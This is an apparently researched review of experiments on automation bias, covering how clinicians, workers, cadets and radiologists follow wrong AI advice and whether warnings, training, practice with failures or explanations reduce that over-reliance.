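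The opposite mistake is probably more common, because people like tools that make work feel easier. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ong and colleagues gave clinicians challenging eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. With the AI, the clinicians rated their mental burden lower and their confidence higher, even when they changed a right answer to a wrong one or kept a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

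An aid can reduce load in two ways. It can take over work such as finding the relevant page of a reference, which leaves people more attention for judging what they read, or it can take over the judging. People may feel equally relieved either way, so researchers who measure only how demanding the work feels can't tell which has happened. They also need to measure the errors people make when the aid is wrong.

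### Making disagreement more work

The studies so far measured how much effort people chose to make. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of effort at random in an experiment with 2,784 online workers.

Each worker looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A statement above each table gave a figure that was, "according to the AI", the company's emissions for a given year and category. The worker had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written these statements themselves, without an AI, so that they could control the errors. When a figure was wrong, half of the workers only had to mark it as incorrect, while the other half also had to find the right figure and type it in.

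Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and they told half of the workers that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus. They then measured performance on the remaining seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions. The experiment therefore tested three parts of the cost-benefit calculation: the effort involved, the apparent reliability of the aid and the reward for being right.

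Only the effort required made a clear difference. Workers who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more of the wrong ones. Neither seeing three wrong suggestions at the start nor the bonus made people noticeably more careful.

Beck and colleagues' results don't fully support their conclusion that requiring a correction reduced people's engagement. The extra work began only after someone had decided that a suggestion was wrong, so workers may have checked just as carefully and then let doubtful figures through to avoid the typing. In terms of the model, the researchers increased the effort of disagreeing without changing the effort of checking. A doctor who has to write a justification before overriding an alert faces the same kind of extra work.

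The extra work did not make people less accurate. Workers who had to supply corrections judged 68% of the suggestions correctly, against 66% for the others. This difference was significant in a simple comparison, but a regression that also accounted for differences between the workers found no effect on accuracy. Accuracy changed little because the workers who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer right ones.

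One table may explain much of this. Its suggested figure was technically correct, but people could recognise that only if they understood two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity. Just 21% got it right, so most people rejected a correct figure. Anything that made them reluctant to object would have improved their score on that table. With different tables, the same requirement could easily have lowered accuracy.

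The failure of the bonus is weak evidence on whether higher stakes help. One worker in ten received £0.75 on top of a fixed £1.95. If everyone had an equal chance, the bonus was worth an average of 7.5 pence for judging ten tables. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people may already have been doing their best. The three early errors are a better test, because anyone tracking the aid's reliability should have noticed them. People may have arrived with firm opinions about AI, or they may have judged each table afresh, in which case the aid's record would hardly matter.

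A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI. Those who viewed it more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions and were less accurate, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. The sceptics rejected more correct suggestions but were more accurate overall. However, the aid was wrong more often than it was right, so someone who rejected all seven suggestions would have scored 57%, not far below the average worker. With a reliable aid, the same scepticism could make people less accurate.

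The type of error mattered far more than any of the experimental conditions. By comparing the suggested figure with the table, people caught 82% of the errors where it contained a misspelt or invented number, and about 77% of those where it came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required applying the rules about what counts as a company's emissions. The rules were on the screen each time, but people had to understand them to spot the error.

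People accepted more wrong advice where it was harder to check, as Lyell and Coiera's argument predicts. But those tables may have been harder to read even without a suggestion. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so there is no way to tell how much of the 69% failure rate came from automation bias.

To get reviewers to report more errors, Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that nobody creates work for themselves by finding a fault. They did not test this arrangement, and their results suggest that it would also produce more false objections, which the second group would have to sort out.

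### Looking but not seeing

All of this assumes that people who look at the right information will use it, but experiments by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) and by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found that some people don't. Lyell and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence of looking but not seeing.

Manzey and colleagues suggested that people who trust an aid put less mental effort into processing the evidence, even when they look at it. The effect resembles inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. In the model's terms, an aid can lower *d*, the chance that a check exposes an error, as well as the number of checks. A person may therefore spend just as long on a check but be less likely to find an error.

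The prescribing students did this too. When the software did not flag the dangerous medicine, 46% of those who opened its reference entry prescribed it anyway, according to the 2019 analysis by Lyell and colleagues. So did 35% of the students who worked without the software and opened the same entries. Most of these failures would therefore have happened without the software, perhaps because the students skimmed the entry or didn't understand how it applied to the patient.

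The 11-point difference may understate the software's effect. Fewer students opened the entry when the software was present but raised no alert, and those who did were probably the more careful ones.

When the alert was a false alarm, it seems to have caused most of the failures. Of the students who opened an entry that contradicted the alert, 45.9% withheld the safe medicine anyway. Without an alert, students withheld the equivalent medicine in only about 8% of the same scenarios. Students who saw the alert may have searched the entry for something to justify it, and drug references list so many cautions that a nervous student could probably find one. If so, the failure was more one of interpretation than of attention, and clearer wording in the reference might help.

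The time someone spends looking doesn't reliably show whether they have noticed an error. Beck and colleagues found that people spent an average of 55 seconds both on the tables they judged correctly and on those they got wrong. They also spent almost the same time on right and wrong suggestions (55 and 54 seconds), so errors didn't generally slow them down.

The prescribing data allow a rough estimate of how much a hospital would gain by requiring everyone to open the relevant reference entry. With incorrect alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine in 77% of the simple and complex scenarios. If they had all opened the entry and done as well as those who chose to, they would have missed it in 46%, about the same as the 47% they missed without alerts. The rate at which they obeyed false alarms would have fallen from 67% to 46%, still far above the 8% for students with no alert. Compulsory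 checking could thus remove nearly all of the omission errors that incorrect alerts added, but only about a third of the added commission errors. This estimate is probably optimistic, because students required to open a reference are likely to read it less carefully than those who chose to.

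## Training, warnings and practice with failures

Researchers use the word "training" for several remedies. They may warn people that an aid makes mistakes, teach them about automation bias, have them practise with an aid that fails, or rely on broader education in the job or in AI. These remedies are meant to change different things, so one can succeed where another fails.

| Remedy | What it aims to change |
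|---|---|
| Warning that the aid can err | How reliable people believe the aid to be |
| Teaching about automation bias | Whether people notice that they are deferring to the aid |
| Practice in which the aid fails | Beliefs about reliability, and the habit of checking |
| Expertise in the job or in AI | The chance that someone who looks at a wrong answer recognises it |

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which affects experts as well as novices. This is unsurprising if the aid people practice with seldom fails, because each hour without a failure gives them another reason to trust it.

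### Telling people that the aid can be wrong

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from people who had received a warning, including Skitka's students and the medical students in the e-prescribing experiment. They still made many errors when the aid failed, so a warning is not enough. Neither experiment had an unwarned group for comparison, so neither can show how much the warning helped.

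In *Check the box!*, participants used an AI-based dashboard to choose between job applicants. The researchers warned some of them that the system could make errors and gave the others only general information about it. They took the idea of a warning from the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory in which people either examine information carefully or take a mental shortcut. People are more likely to take the shortcut when they are short of time or find the source credible. Someone who doesn't know a system's limits may find it more credible than it is, and a warning should correct that.

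Participants who heard about errors scored higher than the control group on the measures of verification. They also rated their own decisions more highly. Across all participants, those who verified more chose more suitable applicants.

Even together, these findings do not show that the warning led to better choices. The link between verification and good choices is a correlation, and conscientious people may both check more and choose better, with or without a warning. The higher self-ratings are not very reassuring either, because if a warning makes people surer of their decisions without improving them, they may be less willing to reconsider a bad one.

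Warnings also usually omit the information people most need, which is how often the aid is wrong and in which kinds of case. "Highly accurate but occasionally wrong" describes both an aid that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 99.9% of the time. On the figures used earlier, where an error does 100 units of harm and a check exposes 80% of errors, a check prevents an average of 4 units of harm with the first aid and 0.08 with the second. Someone who hears only that the aid can err can't tell whether to check everything or almost nothing.

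### Teaching people about the bias

In flight simulations, Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues taught some participants what automation bias is and encouraged them to verify the system's information. *Check the box!* reports that participants trained this way in one experiment performed better than both a control group and people who had only received prompts to verify, so the explanation seems to have helped beyond the prompts alone. In the 2001 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, however, training seems to have made no difference.

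*Check the box!* gives only an overall result for the successful experiment, which could hide a real improvement in one of the two kinds of error. Teaching people about the bias might do more to prevent commission errors, where they follow wrong advice, than omission errors, where they miss a problem because no alert appeared. Advice can itself remind people of the lesson, but when there is no alert they have to remember it unprompted, perhaps for an hour at a time.

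The EU's AI Act also relies on awareness. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants, and the people overseeing them must be able to remain aware of automation bias. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). An employer can show that its recruiters have attended a course on automation bias much more easily than it can show that they catch more errors afterwards. The flight experiments give mixed support for expecting that improvement.

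### Practising with an aid that fails

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested whether people learn more from seeing an aid fail than from being warned that it might. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system that kept oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure within safe limits. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the steps to deal with it. The participant then had to follow those steps and order the repair.

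Participants could check the aid against tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the past four minutes. They had to click to see each reading, which disappeared after ten seconds. This made checking a little laborious, but it let the researchers record what each person had looked at. Meanwhile, participants had to write down one reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey published the best-known of these experiments in 2008. With 24 participants, they tested the effect of practice in which the aid sometimes named the wrong fault. They measured complacency by comparing the readings people looked at with those needed to verify a diagnosis. People who had met false diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning.

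The practice reduced complacency but didn't eliminate it. Some participants still followed a false diagnosis, and they tended to be the ones who had checked least. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey concluded that complacency can lead to commission errors but doesn't always, since a person who doesn't check properly may still notice that something is wrong. They based their case for the training on improved checking, which is easier to show in 24 people than a fall in errors.

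People who had encountered false diagnoses during practice monitored the system no more closely than the others while the aid was raising no alarm. They had learned to question the aid's diagnoses, but they still relied on it to alert them to problems.

This observation came from an exploratory analysis, so Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested it with the opposite kind of practice in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They recruited 24 engineering students and later excluded one for not following instructions. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During practice, the aid then handled all ten faults correctly for half of the students and missed two of the ten for the other half. To make sure the second group noticed the misses, the experimenter had them record every fault and told them after each 20-minute block how well they had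 done.

All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid dealt correctly with the first nine, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a false diagnosis for the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information per minute while no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Students who overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18.2% |
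| Students who overlooked the second missed fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |

The difference at the first missed fault is large, but the groups were small, since the percentages seem to represent about eight students out of ten and two out of eleven. The comparison is a fair test of what practice adds because both groups had received the same warning. The practice combined failures with feedback on the faults that students had missed, and this feedback was much more informative than the random feedback in Singh and colleagues' experiment.

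By the second missed fault, the two groups were almost equal. The students who had only received a warning seem to have learned from their first experience of a failure. On this evidence, practice teaches people only what they would learn on the job, but it does so before an error can hurt anyone. This is more valuable where failures are rare or hard to notice. In the simulation, an undetected fault soon pushed the system into a critical state, but a doctor who misses a drug interaction may never find out, and so may never learn from it.

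Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, studied experience with such an aid more directly. They varied how long people worked with it before it failed, and whether that failure was the person's first or second. They found that failures had stronger effects than time spent working with the aid, which fits the sudden improvement after a single missed fault.

Practice with missed faults did not reduce commission errors. When the aid gave its false diagnosis at the end of the session, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost the same share in each group. By then, all of them had worked through two faults that the aid had failed to report. For earlier faults, students who followed the false diagnosis had looked at an average of 49% of the relevant readings, compared with 89% for those who rejected it. About a fifth of those who followed it had looked at all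 the information that contradicted it without taking it in.

Bahner and colleagues concluded that people judge each function of an aid separately, so training should include failures of every function. They see this as a good sign, because people who lose trust only in the function that failed can keep using the rest. But it also makes training more demanding. Their aid had two main functions, an alarm and a diagnosis. A language model can summarise a patient's notes, suggest a diagnosis, calculate a dose and cite a guideline, and each of these can go wrong in several ways. If people learn only about the failures they have experienced, no course could cover them all.

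Lessons may not always stay so narrow. Bahner and colleagues cite an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996) in which distrust spread from one function of a system to another. Their own finding that omission and commission errors were unrelated comes from 23 people, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Choosing how often the aid should fail during practice is also difficult. In this experiment, it missed 20% of the practice faults and mishandled 21% of those in the test, so practice gave students an accurate idea of how often it would fail. Real aids may fail far less often. If an aid is right 99% of the time but people come out of training believing that it is right 80% of the time, they will value a check at 16 units when it is worth only 0.8. They would then waste effort on most of their checks, or stop checking once they noticed how rarely it helped. A trainer could tell people that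 the aid fails more often in the exercise than at work, but they might not adjust for this correctly.

Bahner and colleagues do not report whether the extra monitoring made students worse at their other tasks, or more likely to reject a correct diagnosis. No group worked without the aid, so some of the 18.2% who overlooked faults the aid missed after practice might have overlooked them even without it. The experiment is still the best evidence for any form of training, because it compares two randomly chosen groups and shows a large fall in actual errors.

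### Doctors trained to use AI

Many hospitals and universities now teach AI literacy, which usually combines warnings about an AI system's weaknesses with instruction in how to use it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

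Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. Half of the doctors received the model's suggestions unchanged. The other half received suggestions for the same six cases, but the researchers had inserted errors into three of them. About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to look at the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician.

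Three doctors who did not know which group each answer came from then scored the answers, giving credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors who received unchanged suggestions averaged 84.9%, against 73.3% for those who received some wrong ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The doctor's first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

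These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected scores only in the other three cases, the gap there would be about twice as large, at 28 points for the overall score and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis.

The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 30. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a related trial with 60 doctors, has the same limitation because all of its participants had also received AI training.

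The 14-point gap also does not measure automation bias alone, because it may combine the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of good advice. For example, the raw averages differ by almost 12 points. If the same doctors would have scored 78% without any AI, nearly seven of those points would be the benefit of good advice and fewer than five would be the harm of wrong advice.

AI training might also help by reducing under-reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, and the difference was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their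 first impressions, although they tested neither explanation. If that is what happened, a good course could raise accuracy even if it did not reduce automation bias.

Courses could also have students practice with failures instead of just describing them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's abilities and limits with a chatbot exercise. The Berlin experiments suggest that the exercise matters more than the lecture, as long as students find out when the chatbot has misled them.

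### Military cadets and the public

A political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, asks states to train military personnel in the capabilities and limits of AI systems, partly to reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) offers some encouraging evidence. The study compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of a similar age who had also attended university.

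Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After they answered, they usually received advice that the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

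The cadets switched to wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. These rates understate the problem because they include trials in which the advice was right. Using a statistical model, Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it in 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%. By both measures, the public switched to wrong advice more than twice as often as the cadets.

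Military education is only one possible explanation for the difference between the cadets and the public. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, which is barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also mostly men at a single American institution, while the public came from nine countries.

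The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and a measure of AI background. None of these factors predicted who would follow wrong advice. This makes it less likely that the cadets did better because they were better at the task. But it also counts against AI literacy as the explanation, because people who knew more about AI should then have followed less wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that training caused the difference.

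Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These rates may not show that the cadets avoided over-reliance without rejecting more good advice, because they seem to include trials in which the advice agreed with the person's first answer. People were counted as following advice only if they switched to it, so someone who was right from the start and then received correct advice would count as having rejected it. With 702 people, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 1,560 easier trials with AI advice. The comparison uses 1,592, so it appears to cover all such trials, not just those in which the advice differed from the person's first answer.

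The cadets probably gave fewer wrong first answers than the public, so they would have needed to switch less often. If they still switched to correct advice about as often as the public did, they may have been more willing to accept it when their first answer was wrong. That would make them better judges of both correct and incorrect advice, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm this.

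Another result seems to support that reading. Cadets switched their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public switched in about 11.5% of trials with either description. Although paying attention to an adviser's record is generally sensible, it couldn't help the cadets here because the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

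The cadets treated AI and human advisers almost identically, switching in 6.5% of trials with AI advisers and 6.1% with human ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar result with doctors, whose accuracy fell by about the same amount whether researchers attributed the same wrong advice to an AI or to a human expert. If people defer to any confident adviser when they are unsure of themselves, a course that explains how language models make mistakes may address only part of the problem.

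### Experience in the job

Expertise in the work itself might offer better protection, because an expert can notice an aid's mistake without already distrusting the aid. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) partly supports this. The radiologists first read ten mammograms with correct suggestions from a supposed AI, which gave them a reason to trust it. Its suggestions were then wrong for 12 of the next 40 mammograms.

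| Readers | Correct with right suggestions | Correct with wrong suggestions | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

Moderate experience made little difference. Even the most experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong, although they were right more than twice as often as the novices. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so an evaluation that used only correct suggestions would not have shown the value of experience.

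The experts may have done better because they were less inclined to defer, or because they were better at reading mammograms. The experiment had no unaided baseline, so it can't separate the two explanations. If skill was the main reason, a short course on automation bias is unlikely to give a novice the same protection.

Experience may also protect people less when an aid fails to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The sample was small and contained more AI errors than a real clinic would see, but the study included the unaided baseline that Dratsch and colleagues lacked.

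Pilots may have the same weakness. In a 1998 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than less experienced ones. Experts can use their knowledge to reject a wrong suggestion, but when the aid gives no alert, they first have to decide to look for a problem.

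## Explanations of the aid's advice

An expert's knowledge helps protect against an aid's mistakes. Designers try to give people without that knowledge some of the same protection by explaining why the aid gave its advice. Experimenters have mostly tested four kinds of explanation.

| Kind of explanation | Example | What the person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features or image regions | A heatmap over the part of a chest X-ray that most influenced the AI's diagnosis | Whether that region supports the diagnosis |
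| Stated reasons | Two sentences arguing for one answer to a logic question | Whether the argument is sound |
| Similar cases | Earlier spinal X-rays, with and without fractures, beside the new one | Whether the cases are alike in the ways that matter |
| A language model's written rationale | A paragraph giving the steps to an answer, perhaps with links to sources | Whether the facts and steps are right |

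Older AI systems typically pick an answer from a fixed list, and a separate method estimates which parts of the input influenced that answer. A language model writes its reasons the same way it writes its answer, so the reasons can take almost any form. They may also have little to do with how the model arrived at the answer.

### Exposing errors or winning trust

People who favour explanations expect them to expose errors. If an explanation shows that an AI diagnosed pneumonia from an irrelevant part of an X-ray, the doctor should doubt the diagnosis. If they are right, people given explanations should accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

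Sceptics predict that people will treat any explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and will accept more of its answers, right or wrong.

Both predictions imply that explanations will help people when the advice is right, so only cases with wrong advice can distinguish between them. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an improvement with explanations, but the researchers acknowledge that they used only cases in which the advice was correct. Explanations that just made people more obedient would have produced the same improvement.

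A similar problem arises when the AI is much more accurate than the people using it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this in earlier experiments that seemed to favour explanations. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made these people defer more would have improved their accuracy, and they would have done best by always accepting the AI's answer.

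### Explaining reviews and logic questions

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 online workers, many of whom failed a screening test, and ended up with about 100 in each condition. Some workers classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right 84% of the time. Others answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right on 65% of them.

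One group did each task without the AI. Another saw the AI's recommendation and how confident it was, and the remaining groups also saw explanations. For reviews, the explanations were highlighted words or phrases that supported the recommendation. At the time, no automated method could produce reasonable explanations for the LSAT questions, so one of the researchers wrote them, including an argument for each wrong answer.

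On the beer reviews, unaided workers were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was also better than the AI alone. With highlights added, they were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong, as the sceptics would predict. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, so a one-point gain on those would cancel a loss of about five points on the other eight. A company that looked only at overall accuracy could conclude that its explanations were harmless even if they made the AI's mistakes harder to catch.

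On the book reviews, however, explaining the recommended answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, compared with showing only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews for themselves. If so, the highlights only did harm where people had trouble recognising an error. The workers could also have learned to rely on the AI less, because they found out after each review whether they had been right.

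Better explanations didn't solve the problem. Highlights chosen by a person were no more effective than those produced automatically. Adding the case for the second most likely answer didn't help significantly either, whether it was shown every time or only when the AI was unsure. The second approach did make people agree with the AI less when it was unsure, but they then had to find the right answer themselves.

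### Heatmaps for hospital clinicians

Online workers judging beer reviews may put little effort into examining an explanation. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

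Each clinician was to diagnose two cases without AI as a baseline, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased model. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account by Malcom and Smith from the researchers' university, gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray the AI had based its prediction on.

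| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline for all clinicians) | 73.0% | – |
| Standard AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased AI reduced accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. Jabbour and colleagues reported a non-significant improvement of 2.3 points and concluded that the explanations did not mitigate the harm.

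That conclusion is a little too strong. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the explanations could have removed more than half of the harm or added to it. Average accuracy was also slightly higher with heatmaps for both models, so there is no sign that heatmaps made the clinicians more gullible.

Even a small improvement could matter to a hospital that doesn't know when its AI is biased. Taken at face value, the averages imply that the AI does more harm than good once the biased model makes more than about 20% of the predictions without explanations, or about 33% with them. But the results are too uncertain to rely on this difference.

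The heatmaps probably did so little because they were hard to use. According to Malcom and Smith, some of them highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density, which is common in patients over 80. To benefit, a clinician had to understand what the heatmap represented, realise that bone density had no bearing on pneumonia, and then discount the prediction. They still had to make the diagnosis themselves, which clinicians without AI got right 73% of the time.

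Other experiments with medical images have also found little benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced it. The last increase was not significant, and it might have come from practice if the neurosurgeons always saw the highlights last, as the order of the conditions suggests.

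### Mazes with a highlighted path

These results led many researchers to conclude that explanations have no effect on over-reliance or make it worse. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that the explanations in earlier experiments had saved people too little work. For example, checking an AI's explanation of the calories in each ingredient of a meal takes about as long as estimating the calories oneself. Someone who finds both tedious may just accept the AI's answer.

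Five studies tested this with 731 online workers in total. Each worker saw a maze with four possible exits and had to say which one could be reached from the start. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some workers also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this route always passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

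The researchers varied how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much people earned for a right answer.

| What varied | Comparison | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Highlighted route or no explanation, on a 10 × 10 maze | No detectable difference |
| | The same on a 25 × 25 maze | No detectable difference |
| | The same on a 50 × 50 maze | Lower with the route |
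| Explanation difficulty | Highlighted route or written directions, on 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 mazes | Lower with the highlighted route |
| | Route that turns blue after crossing a wall, or any other explanation, on a 50 × 50 maze | Lowest with the blue route |
| Reward | 50 cents or 1 cent for each right answer, on a 50 × 50 maze | Lower with 50 cents |

The explanation helped with the largest mazes because it saved people the most work there. It showed a route, so people could check the AI's answer by following a line instead of solving the whole maze. Accuracy also improved on these mazes, so people weren't simply rejecting more of the AI's answers, although the researchers had not planned the accuracy analysis in advance.

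The smallest mazes are weaker evidence for the theory because Vasconcelos and colleagues kept only those that all their testers could solve. People therefore had little need of the AI, and there may have been too little over-reliance for an explanation to reduce. On the medium mazes, the estimate favoured the highlighted route but was too uncertain to show a difference.

The written directions are a better test. They described the same route as the highlighting, in the form "left, up, right, up", so they contained the same evidence of an error. But people had to trace each step on the maze themselves, and they relied on the AI's wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation. This suggests that a complete and accurate explanation can still fail to reduce over-reliance because it takes too much effort to use. The result also counts against the idea that any explanation makes people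 more trusting.

When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though this result comes from only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong answers. It shows that people will disregard advice they can see is wrong. The colour change has limited practical use, however, because software that can recognise an illegal route could reject the answer itself, and a real aid usually can't mark its own mistakes.

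The size of the reward may explain why it had an effect in the maze study, when a bonus did not make people noticeably more careful in Beck and colleagues' experiment. That bonus was worth only a few pence on average, whereas workers in the maze study could earn 50 cents for each right answer in one half of the test, or about $4 in all, which matched the usual payment for taking part.

In the last study, 76 workers chose between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment until people had no clear preference. People gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more when the explanation was a highlighted route than when it was written directions. These amounts were small, since 19 credits on a medium maze were worth less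 than two cents, but people valued explanations most where checking the answer would otherwise have taken the most effort.

### Explanations that let people verify an answer

The mazes were unusually well suited to explanations because only one exit was right and no valid route could lead to a wrong one. But a wrong diagnosis can have several good reasons in its favour. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) bases a general theory on this difference, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer.

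They compared a maze with a type of mathematical problem that is hard to solve but easy to check. For example, it may take an enormous search to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection in turn. With a good explanation, the AI likewise does the search and the person can quickly check the result.

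The kind of explanation matters less than whether it lets the reader check the AI's answer. Fok and Weld illustrate this with two pieces of highlighted text. When an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted biography that says so, the reader can quickly confirm the answer. When it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader can't confirm the answer from that passage alone, because the reviewer may go on to say that the film was terrible.

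An explanation that reveals bad reasoning can still leave people unsure whether the answer is right. An AI may reach the right diagnosis for the wrong reason, and a doctor who rejects its reasoning may also reject the diagnosis. An AI may also give a credible reason for a wrong answer. An explanation can therefore help people check an answer without describing how the AI reached it. If a language model guessed the answer to a sum and then wrote out a valid calculation, the calculation would be an excellent way to check the answer, even though the model hadn't used it to get there.

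An inaccurate aid can still be useful if people can verify its answers. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI identifies only 10% of images correctly, but a person can always tell when it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone accepts those answers and identifies the remaining 90% of images unaided, for an expected accuracy of 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.8), or 82%. If they couldn't tell which answers were right, they would do better to ignore the AI.

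Fok and Weld's main evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that in 24 of these, the explanations did not let people verify the AI's recommendations. In 21 of the 24, people with explanations did not outperform both unaided people and the AI alone. In the other three, people with explanations did outperform both, but perhaps only because of the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. In all five results where Fok and Weld judged that the explanations let people verify the recommendations, people with explanations outperformed both.

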